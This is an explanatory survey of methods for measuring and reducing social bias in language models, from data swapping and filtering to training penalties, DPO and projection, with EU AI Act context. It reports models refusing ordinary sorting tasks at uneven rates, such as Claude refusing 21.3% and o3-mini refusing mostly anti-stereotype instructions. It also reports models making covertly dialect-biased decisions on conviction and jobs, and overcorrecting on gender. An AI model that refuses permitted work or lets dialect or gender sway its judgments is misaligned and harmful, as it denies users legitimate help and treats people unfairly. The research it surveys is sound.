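Gender is the easiest attribute to swap because English sentences often mention it in passing. "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he". Writers tend to mention age or religion only when it matters to the sentence, so swapping it usually introduces an error. Plain swapping turned "the kids" into "the over-70s" in a sentence about an athlete's fans, and a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one. For age and religion, the checks avoided many such errors, but mostly by blocking swaps, and the text stayed nearly as skewed as before.

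The imbalance score also doesn't show whether male or female words are more common. Plain swapping changed at least one male word to a female one in about 190,000 sentences. Even if each of those sentences had only one word to change, this would leave roughly 402,000 male words and 425,000 female ones. So the 0.121 in the table almost certainly describes a text with more female words than male ones, and that overshoot matters when a model trains on the text.

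Parihar and colleagues try to fix unnatural swaps by adding context. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words, then uses a larger language model to rewrite the sentence with more detail, so that it looks more like ordinary text. Small models can have trouble with sentences written by larger ones, so the next step filters them. It samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups them by meaning, and measures uncertainty by how widely the probability spreads across the meanings. The researchers discard the most uncertain sentences (30%, for example) and fine-tune the small model on the rest. Across five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they report less bias than with ordinary CDA and no loss of language ability. However, the baselines they list omit an important comparison, a model fine-tuned on the same news text without any swapping.

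### Counting some passages more, and deleting others

Reweighting leaves the sentences unchanged but alters how much each one affects training. In the example corpus, 160 engineer sentences have "he" and 40 have "she". To make the two groups count equally, a developer could give each "he" sentence a weight of 100/160 = 0.625 and each "she" sentence 100/40 = 2.5. The training procedure multiplies each sentence's prediction error by its weight. This is close to in-processing, but the text's composition determines the weights. Resampling has a similar effect without weights, because the developer repeats the "she" sentences or drops 120 of the "he" sentences.

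Unlike swapping, neither method can turn a pregnant woman into a pregnant man. But neither adds new information about the smaller group, and the weights can become extreme. Small Heap contains 16,725 words for Christians and 377 for Buddhists. To give both groups equal influence, a developer would have to count each mention of Buddhists about 44 times, along with any errors or clichés around it. The Fraunhofer team notes that the target could be each group's share of the population instead of equal shares, which would require different weights.

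The simplest training-data filters delete documents that contain blocklisted words, while others use a classifier to score each passage for toxicity. The Fraunhofer filter looks for stereotypes in two steps. First, a small language model flags sentences that might express a belief about a group. A larger model then records features of the wording, such as whether the sentence is about one person or a whole group, and a formula converts these features into a strength score between 0 and 1. Of about 556,000 Small Heap sentences that mentioned gender, age or religion, the first step flagged 6.6%, and the second narrowed this to the 2.8% that the filter deletes.

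A filter can remove openly stated stereotypes from the training data. One gave the sentence "Men are only interested in sex and are not interested in parenting" a score of 0.86 and removed it. But a filter like this scores each sentence separately, and most of what a model learns about groups probably doesn't come from openly stated stereotypes. If 90 out of 100 nurses in a text are women, a model can learn to associate nursing with women even if no single sentence is objectionable.

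### Pretraining on changed text

Properly testing a change to the pretraining text requires pretraining a model from scratch. Even BERT, which is tiny by current standards, takes over 500 hours of graphics-processor time (GPU-hours) to pretrain. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut that to about 30 in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* by using a small BERT-like model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The text includes speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. All their experiments together took about 700 GPU-hours, not much more than pretraining BERT once.

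A model that takes less compute to train is useful here only if it responds to debiasing as BERT does. Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing methods to BERT and two BabyLMs and compared the changes in bias and language ability. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and ability as the average of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The changes in the 30-hour BabyLM had a correlation of 0.981 with those in BERT, compared with 0.796 for the BabyLM trained for much longer. These are canonical correlations, which weight the two measures to give the best match, so they overstate the similarity when there are so few methods to compare. Still, both models' bias moved in similar directions under most of the methods, which is enough for a first screening.

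The small model trained on the unaltered text picked up bias early, while its language ability improved more gradually. Yahia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B. Trhlik and colleagues then used two-sided CDA, adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term. The original text had about twice as many male terms as female ones, and the copies balanced the two and made the corpus about 59% larger. Because more text alone might change the scores, they also pretrained a control model on a corpus padded with the same number of random duplicate sentences. They compared all the models over the same 140,000 training steps, so a larger corpus didn't mean longer training.

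The model trained on balanced text was slower to learn some features of language but eventually came close to the baseline, and its bias grew much less than the baseline's. The control model had the same drop in language ability but only a small reduction in bias, so most of the reduction came from the swapping rather than the repetition. The pattern held across four random seeds, which is reassuring because changing the seed alone moved the scores a lot in Yahia and colleagues' models. Trhlik and colleagues show curves rather than tabulated scores, so it is easier to say that CDA reduced bias than to say by how much.

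Perturbation augmentation is a more flexible kind of swapping, in which a trained model rewrites a passage to change a person's gender or race and corrects the surrounding words. It can also introduce non-binary people, which a list of "he" and "she" pairs cannot do. The rewriting changed 84.9% of the passages, nearly all by gender. Training on the rewritten text reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved language ability, perhaps because the rewriting also fixed some badly written sentences. The researchers left out age because those rewrites contained more errors, which fits the Fraunhofer team's experience.

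Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether toxic text makes a model more biased. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the corpus as toxic or hateful, a surprisingly high share for text partly meant for children. The researchers first had a large language model rewrite those sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and deleted the few it couldn't fix. This barely reduced bias. Deleting all the toxic sentences instead clearly reduced bias, but slightly weakened the model's language ability. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences weakened language ability just as much but reduced bias less.

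One suggested explanation is that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. A simpler one is that it made the stereotypes more polite but kept them, since it was instructed to preserve the meaning. If so, what the sentences say about people matters more than how rudely they say it. The control doesn't settle this, because toxic sentences probably mention women and minorities more often than random ones do. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention these groups as often as the toxic ones do.

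These are the best experiments of their kind because only the text varies and the model has no earlier training to overcome. But they are limited to English, to small models that fill in blanks, and to intrinsic bias, since a BabyLM can't do tasks such as screening job applications. Yahia and colleagues varied the pretraining data of larger models and found inconsistent effects. However, they changed the quality filter and the mix of sources, while Trhlik and colleagues changed the balance of groups directly. Targeted changes probably work better, but nobody has yet shown this on a large model.

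### Fine-tuning on changed text, with the missing control

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Researchers usually test debiased text by fine-tuning such a model on it and comparing the model's bias scores before and after. The Fraunhofer team argues that this comparison confuses the effect of debiasing with the effect of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on any text can change a bias score. They recommend comparing three models: the pretrained model, the same model fine-tuned on the original text, and the same model fine-tuned on the debiased text. The difference between the second and the third is the effect of debiasing.

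*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* did this for gender with three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The second condition used unaltered Small Heap sentences with gendered words, in about the same quantity as the debiased text. The paper reports four standard bias tests. CrowS-Pairs gives the stereotype score, where 50 is neutral. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences about a targeted group and about the majority; 0 is neutral and negative values show bias against the targeted group. HONEST measures how often the model completes sentences in a hurtful way, so lower is better. The BBQ score measures how much the model relies on stereotypes when the information given doesn't answer a question, and 0 is neutral. HellaSwag tests ability rather than bias, by asking for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

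| Model and fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias | HONEST | BBQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B**, none | 52.5 | −1.42 | 0.158 | 0.012 | 37.5% |
| Original text | 51.3 | −1.17 | 0.182 | 0.002 | 37.6% |
| Plain swapping | 56.6 | −1.43 | 0.178 | 0.080 | 37.2% |
| Checked swapping | 53.8 | −1.52 | 0.197 | 0.001 | 37.4% |
| **Llama 3.2 1B**, none | 63.8 | −1.24 | 0.208 | 0.112 | 47.7% |
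| Original text | 64.4 | −0.80 | 0.146 | 0.065 | 44.5% |
| Plain swapping | 61.3 | −1.20 | 0.148 | 0.059 | 44.3% |
| Checked swapping | 61.6 | −1.08 | 0.159 | 0.050 | 44.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, none | 64.1 | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Original text | 60.3 | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Plain swapping | 63.1 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Checked swapping | 62.5 | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.077 | 54.6% |

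Fine-tuning the 8B model on the checked text moves its RedditBias score from −4.75 to −1.55, but fine-tuning it on ordinary, male-heavy text moves the score to −1.16. Without that control, the checked text would seem to have greatly reduced the bias. Over the three models and four bias tests, fine-tuning on the checked text beats the pretrained model in 9 of 12 comparisons, but beats ordinary fine-tuning in only 4. An older debiased version of Small Heap, with neutral words in place of gendered ones, did no better overall. It left the 8B model's CrowS-Pairs score at 64.1 and raised its BBQ score to 0.155.

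These tests show no consistent benefit from debiased text. They also don't establish that it makes models more biased, because many of the differences are small and the team used a fixed random seed.

Fine-tuning can also reduce language ability when the text contains no swapped sentences. The Llama models lost 3 to 6 points on HellaSwag after fine-tuning, whether or not the text contained swaps. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, training on duplicate sentences did as much damage as training on swapped ones. Parihar and colleagues attribute the loss of language ability that often follows CDA to unnatural swapped sentences. Such sentences probably don't help, but they can't explain the losses that occurred without them in these two studies.

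The debiased text had one clear effect, on the words models used for stereotypically male jobs. The Fraunhofer team had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times for each of 20 jobs, and counted the gendered words. For stereotypically male jobs, 79% of the pretrained 8B model's gendered words were male. Fine-tuning on the original text barely changed that share (80%), while the checked text brought it to within 3 points of an even 50%. For stereotypically female jobs, however, the share of female words was 71% before fine-tuning, 60% after the original text and 74% after the checked text. Plain swapping overshot badly, raising the female share to 85% for stereotypically female jobs and to 64% even for stereotypically male jobs such as engineer and mechanic.

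This is the same problem as in the example corpus. The pipeline changed male words to female ones but never the reverse, so the training text gained many female engineers and hardly any male nurses. Two-sided CDA might well have prevented this, but the team didn't test it because it would have doubled the training text.

The size of the fine-tuning set may matter too. The models were fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens of debiased text after pretraining on a much larger amount of ordinary text. Whether a larger or better-targeted set can outweigh what a model learned in pretraining depends on how corrections at different stages interact. The Fraunhofer team recommends debiasing throughout a model's lifecycle.

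### What lists and filters miss

Swapping only changes words on a list, and good lists are hard to write. For gender, the Fraunhofer team had GPT-4.1 generate over 1,100 candidate words for women and over 1,300 for men, and kept 142 pairs. It dropped "manager" because the word doesn't reliably refer to a man. For middle age, it kept only 19 words, since words like "parent" could describe people of almost any age. The main experiments also covered only two genders.

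The lists leave out personal names because names are ambiguous. That is reasonable for counting groups, but it leaves a large gap in debiasing. If "Emily said she loved dancing" becomes "Emily said he loved dancing", the name still predicts the hobby even though the pronoun no longer does. A model can therefore still learn an implicit stereotype from names when the pronouns are perfectly balanced. This matters in hiring, where first names alone can change which applicants a model accepts. A developer could swap names too, but that would introduce many more factual errors.

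Another limitation of checked swapping is that it skips sentences with years and political or historical words, to avoid inventing facts. Those sentences keep whatever skew they had, and text about presidents and wars is probably more skewed towards men than most text.

Filters can also remove too much. The Fraunhofer filter gave "he's a muslim somali immigrant" a stereotype score of 0.723, above the deletion threshold of 0.626, although the sentence only describes a man. It gave 0.99 to a sentence that criticised racist and sexist people. The team considers such false positives acceptable for now because it expects that deleting too many sentences won't undermine mitigation. That may be true for a large group, but if a group has only a few hundred mentions, each wrongly deleted sentence further reduces its coverage, and the remaining sentences may be less ordinary.

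If a filter's training labels mark African-American English as offensive, the filter will remove such text and the model will learn less of how African Americans write. Filtering can also remove knowledge that a model needs. The Fraunhofer team cites experiments with toxicity filtering in which 1.5-billion-parameter models that generated less toxic text were also worse at recognising it. A company that wants its model to moderate hate speech might therefore prefer to keep some in the training text, perhaps with labels.

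The cost of retraining limits all of these methods. A developer who finds a bias after pretraining can correct the text in a few days, but the model won't change until someone trains it again. Retraining is a minor nuisance when it takes 30 GPU-hours, but for a model like Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, almost no one except the company that made it can afford to do it.

### What EU law requires of training data

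The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system is meant to be used and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

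These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as those covered by Annex I.

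Article 10 doesn't prescribe swapping, weighting or filtering, and it doesn't specify how much balance is enough. The Fraunhofer results suggest that a provider could improve its data considerably and still have a model that scores no better on bias tests. Checking for bias can also require information that privacy law normally restricts, such as people's ethnicity or religion. The original Act made an exception for high-risk systems, and the amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers of high-risk systems may use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and when synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

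## What can changing the training process correct?

In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, so a developer can target the model's behaviour directly, whereas changing the training text affects behaviour only through what the model learns from it. The main in-processing methods are a penalty for treating groups differently, a second network trained to detect the protected attribute, and preference training on fair and stereotyped answers. Chat models with preference training rarely state stereotypes openly, but there is much less evidence that this training removes hidden associations, and it may have created some new imbalances.

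### A penalty for unequal treatment

The penalty has the same form for a language model as for the bank's loan classifier:

total loss = task loss + λ × disparity

The task loss measures ordinary errors, and the disparity is the gap between groups. Gallegos and colleagues define fairness as keeping that gap within a fixed limit. Adding a penalty for the gap to the task loss replaces the limit with a trade-off, so a model can keep a large gap, but only if closing it would reduce accuracy too much.

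Suppose an employer fine-tunes a model to screen CVs, and training could produce any of three versions:

| Version | Errors | Gap in pass rates | Total loss at λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.4 | At λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points | **0.12** | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| B | 12% | 10 points | 0.13 | **0.16** | 0.20 |
| C | 18% | none | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.18** |

Training favours the version with the lowest total loss, which is A when λ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and C when it is above 0.6. Closing the first ten points of the gap lowers accuracy by 2 points, and closing the last ten lowers it by another 6. Real training moves through a continuous range of models, but λ has the same effect.

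No formula gives the right value of λ. The error figures may also be misleading, because they count any disagreement with past decisions as an error. If the people who rated the old CVs were unfair to women, some of version C's extra "errors" are correct decisions to pass women whom the raters wrongly rejected.

Pass rates are also hard to train on directly because they change in jumps, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore often penalise the difference between the groups' average scores instead. Suppose three men score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and three women score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but with a pass mark of 0.5, two men pass and only one woman does.

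Averages by gender or race can also hide gaps between groups defined by both. If 30% of Black women, 70% of Black men, 70% of white women and 30% of white men passed, and the four groups were the same size, the pass rate would be 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. A penalty on the gender gap and a penalty on the race gap would both be zero, although Black women would pass less than half as often as Black men.

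Individual fairness avoids this problem by comparing people instead of groups. Gallegos and colleagues express it as D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), so the model's outputs for two people may differ no more than the people themselves do. Someone still has to decide which differences between people count towards d. If two CVs differ only in the name, d should be close to zero, and a developer can penalise any difference between their scores.

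For a model that writes text, the penalty can compare word probabilities. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 after "The surgeon said that", the disparity could be log(0.60 / 0.20), or about 1.1, which falls to zero when the two words are equally likely. The same penalty would wrongly train the model to make "she" as likely as "he" after "The king said that". The developer therefore needs a list of contexts in which gender should make no difference, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that any such list depends on a subjective view of the world.

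### Training against a second network

Adversarial debiasing tries to remove the protected attribute from a model's internal representations. An encoder turns each CV into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector to predict whether the applicant is suitable. A second network, the adversary, uses the same vector to guess whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Training alternates between two steps. The adversary gets better at guessing, and then the encoder and classifier adjust to minimise

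task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The encoder is trained to minimize the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, so its combined loss falls when the adversary predicts gender less accurately. Suppose the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105. If the encoder discarded everything related to gender, that probability would fall to 0.5 and the adversary's loss would rise to 0.693, but the task loss would also rise, from 0.30 to 0.40. With λ at 0.5, the combined loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, so training would discard the gender information. With λ at 0.1, it would rise from 0.29 to 0.33, so training would keep the information.

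Adversarial training can catch clues that no word list contains. A CV may never mention gender, but a netball team, a women's college and a certain style of writing can together reveal it. If the model's vector for the CV contained no trace of gender, a classifier that used only that vector would pass men and women at the same rate. Some developers don't want equal pass rates, because they believe the share of suitable applicants differs between men and women. They can give the adversary the classifier's decision and the correct label instead of the vector. If the adversary can't predict gender better from both than from the label alone, the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

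An adversary may fail to recover gender from the encoder's vector because the adversary is too weak. The vector may still contain that information, just as bias can remain in vectors after projection, and a larger network, or the same one with more training, might recover it. A fair test is to freeze the encoder and train a new adversary. Adversarial training also suits classifiers better than chat models, since a chatbot needs information about gender to refer to a user's sister as "she".

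### Preference training on pairs of answers

Preference training for fairness uses pairs of answers to the same request, one fair and one stereotyped. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns to give each answer a score r that predicts which answer people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Training then adjusts the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

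For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P(fair) / old P(fair)) − log(new P(stereotyped) / old P(stereotyped))])

"Old" refers to the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in probability. Suppose the old model gave the fair answer a probability of 0.02 and the stereotyped answer 0.06. (Real answers are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.03, the ratio is 2 for the fair answer and 0.5 for the stereotyped one. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × log 4), or 0.626.

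Unlike the disparity penalty, this loss has no minimum at equality. It keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and reaches 0.489 if the combined change in the ratios is a hundredfold instead of fourfold. This is harmless if the rejected answer is "Women are bad at managing people", since the model should almost never write that. But if the pair is "The engineer checked her drawings" and "The engineer checked his drawings", either answer is acceptable, because the bias lies in a pattern across many stories. If the preferred answer is always the one about a woman, training pushes the model past equality and towards never writing about male engineers.

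The reward models used in training can also introduce bias. *Rejected Dialects* tested reward models on matched texts in African-American English and in the mainstream English of white Americans. They agreed with human preferences 4% less on average for the African-American English texts. They also frequently scored these texts lower and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African-American English. A developer who used such a reward model to train a chat model to be polite about race could also make the chat model less welcoming to many Black users.

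### What training can reach, and what it needs

Swapping words in the data can affect bias only through the sentences that contain those words. In the Fraunhofer experiments, swapping brought words for stereotypically male jobs close to balance but left those for stereotypically female jobs skewed. A training penalty on the gap would act on both sets of words. Training can also act on bias that the data doesn't contain, such as a gap that grows because the model fits the larger group first. Preference training can change the tone of a whole answer, or whether the model helps one group and not another. All of these methods can start from a pretrained model, which takes much less computation than pretraining again on corrected text.

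Training-time methods need access to the model's weights. A company that only sends prompts to a model over the internet usually can't add a term to the model's loss. Penalties and adversaries also need a label for the protected attribute on at least some training examples. CVs rarely state a person's race, guesses from names are often wrong, and EU law restricts the use of such information. Preference training can do without these labels because its pairs show the desired behaviour directly.

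All three methods require developers to decide how the model should behave. For example, half of a model's fictional nurses could be men, the share of men could match labour statistics, or the model could avoid stating gender unless asked. Each target is defensible and would require different training.

### Visible bias and covert bias

Preference training appears to reduce visible bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged other groups. The same was true of only some of the models with instruction or preference training.

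Covert bias can survive this training because it shows in indirect associations or decisions while the model's explicit statements are neutral. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 filled in templates about two groups and two jobs. The model tended to write sentences such as "Women are nurses as Men are surgeons", and then labelled the same sentences as wrong.

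The best-known evidence concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives that psychologists have used since 1933 to study racial stereotypes.

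When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it had only dialect to go on, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A general dislike of non-standard English doesn't explain these stereotypes well, judging by tests with Appalachian English and text full of errors.

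Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated how favourable each model's top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2. The figures below are from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*:

| Favourability of the top adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
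|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the direct and indirect answers widened from about 0.9 to 2.1, almost entirely because the direct answers improved. Hofmann and colleagues are right that human feedback worsens the discrepancy, but this does not show that it made the covert stereotypes worse, because the change in those stereotypes was too small to distinguish from chance. With only nine prompts for each condition, a modest change in either direction could also have gone unnoticed. The two successive commercial models also probably differ in more than human feedback.

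The result also doesn't rule out correcting dialect bias through preference training. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A rater who sees only one answer can reject an insult, but can't tell from it whether the model would have judged the writer more kindly in standard English. Training on matched pairs of texts, with a penalty for judging their writers differently, would address this directly, but none of the studies here tested it.

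Other protected attributes show a similar split. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then gave it and seven other preference-trained models a word association test. A prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is

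bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about the office − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. If the model gives each name five stereotyped words and two others, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the average result was stereotyped for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and the bias was strongest for race. Larger models tended to show stronger associations.

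These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern persists. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used the same kind of test, with medical material, on ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. All ten showed stereotyped associations, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status.

Newer research still finds dialect bias. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models then rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing over half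 a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

Comparing Nigerian Standard English with Nigerian Pidgin improves on earlier work that compared Standard American English with African-American English. The American dialects differ in both their speakers' race and their social prestige, so a simple comparison can't show which of these explains a model's bias. The Nigerian pair differs much more in prestige than in speakers' race. If a model rates only the Pidgin writer as "shady", prestige is the more likely explanation, and training that targets race alone could miss this bias.

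Lee and Lai looked for bias in how models reach an answer. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026, adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people usually sort words more slowly when the instructions go against a stereotype. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the researchers counted the tokens in those steps. A prompt might tell the model to put men with "career" and women with "family", or the reverse, and then ask it to sort the name "Steve". In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 reasoning tokens for the stereotyped instruction and 192 for the reversed one.

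Across ten such tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B mostly showed the same pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens on the stereotyped instruction in most of the race and gender tests. Lee and Lai attribute this to Claude's safety training, but they didn't compare Claude with a version without that training. Claude often recognised that the task was about bias, but this didn't explain where it used more tokens.

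All five models also used more tokens to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant. The extra tokens may therefore reflect any unfamiliar pairing, including one that contradicts a social stereotype. They show that a model has learned a stereotype, as almost any model trained on human writing will have, but not that its answers are unfair, because the instructions specified the answers in advance.

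### When associations become decisions

Covert bias is most worrying if it changes what happens to people, but a model can associate surgeons with men and still judge every surgeon's application fairly. Bai and colleagues accept this, noting that researchers dispute how well implicit bias predicts behaviour in both people and language models. They also don't want a model with no such associations, since it might not recognise a stereotype when someone else uses one.

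Hofmann and colleagues tested how a speaker's dialect affects models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African-American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African-American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist.

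These results show that dialect alone can change a model's choice, but not how large the effect would be in a real murder trial. Courts don't decide such cases from a single tweet, and a model given the full case file might give dialect much less weight. The job results are closer to practice, since some employers already analyse applicants' social media posts.

Bai and colleagues tested milder decisions, such as having a model write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models' decisions favoured 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word associations did. The models refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests and in none of the association tests, so preference training did prevent some biased decisions.

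To link the two, the researchers had GPT-4 complete an association test and then make a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. This probably overstates the link. The decisions closely matched the content of the association tests, so GPT-4 may have been following the associations it had just written down.

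GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it compared people. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. But it still agreed to unfavourable assignments 85% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 59% of the time for other people. An employer could reduce the bias by having a model judge each applicant separately, but this may not remove it. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may strengthen bias in comparisons because it trains models on people's relative judgments, though they didn't test this.

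The other studies provide less evidence about decisions. The Dalhousie scores measure how strongly a model links a writer with words like "reliable" and "corrupt", rather than decisions such as whether to refuse someone a flat. In Lee and Lai's study, the clearest difference in behaviour was in refusals, nearly all of which came in the race tests. o3-mini and Claude had both been through safety training, but they mostly refused opposite kinds of task. o3-mini refused 5.9% of all tasks, and 85% of its refusals came when the instructions went against the stereotype, for instance by linking African-American names with pleasant words. Claude refused 21.3%, and 84% of its refusals came when the instructions followed the stereotype.

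### Overcorrection

Training against a stereotype can also make a model overcorrect. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models sentences in the style of a young schoolchild and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. They paired each stereotypically feminine sentence with a masculine one, matching dolls with action figures, for example, and ballet with football. They scored each sentence by how often the answers went against the stereotype, so a masculine sentence scored 0.8 if a model described the writer as a girl in 8 out of 10 runs.

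| Model | Departure from stereotype, feminine sentences | Departure from stereotype, masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The models often described a child who liked football as a girl, but almost never described a child who liked ballet as a boy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually described the child who wanted to be a firefighter as a girl, though GPT-4o never did. All three always described the child who wanted to be a nurse as a girl. The asymmetry became smaller in the newer models, but this is not necessarily an improvement, because it happened mainly when they went back to matching stereotypically masculine sentences with boys.

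Fulgu and Capraro found more troubling results when they asked GPT-4 whether violence was acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-4 gave an average of 3.34 to harassing a man and 3.61 to sacrificing one person. It gave 1 to harassing a woman in every run, so it treated harassing her as less acceptable than sacrificing a person's life. The gap between men and women was just as clear for abuse but small for torture. The biases didn't appear when they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations.

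Fulgu and Capraro think that preference training caused these asymmetries, because developers paid more attention to women in male roles and violence against women than to men in female roles and violence against men. The contrast between abuse and torture fits this explanation, since abuse is more central to debates about gender. But they had no versions of the models without preference training for comparison. GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned "diversity" when they asked why it had attributed a boy's self-portrait to a girl, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused it.

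Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B before and after post-training, and their results support the idea that later training can increase the representation of women without removing the gender stereotype. Overcorrection can affect sexual orientation as well as gender, since Bai and colleagues found that their models' decisions favoured gay candidates.

One-sided preference pairs could produce this pattern. If the preferred response often has a female engineer in place of a male one, but rarely a male nurse in place of a female one, training will raise the number of women in both jobs. Developers could include pairs in both directions, or measure the share of women in each job across many generated stories and penalise any departure from a stated target. With either approach, they would still need to check attributes that the training didn't target.

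## Can bias be removed from a finished model's internal representations?

Developers can try to correct bias in a finished model without retraining it, by changing the vectors it computes or a small share of its weights. In one strong test, such an edit nearly eliminated race and gender gaps in simulated hiring decisions. Removing stereotypes in general has proved much harder. Information about gender or race usually survives in some form, and the edits can damage the model or change its bias against other groups.

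### Subtracting a direction

Projection removes the part of a vector that points along a "bias direction". Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for word embeddings. The developer collects pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and subtracts one vector from the other in each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among these differences. Using several pairs reduces the influence of meanings that belong to only one of them. Finally, the developer subtracts each word's component along that direction:

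new vector = old vector − (old vector · v) × v

Here v is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

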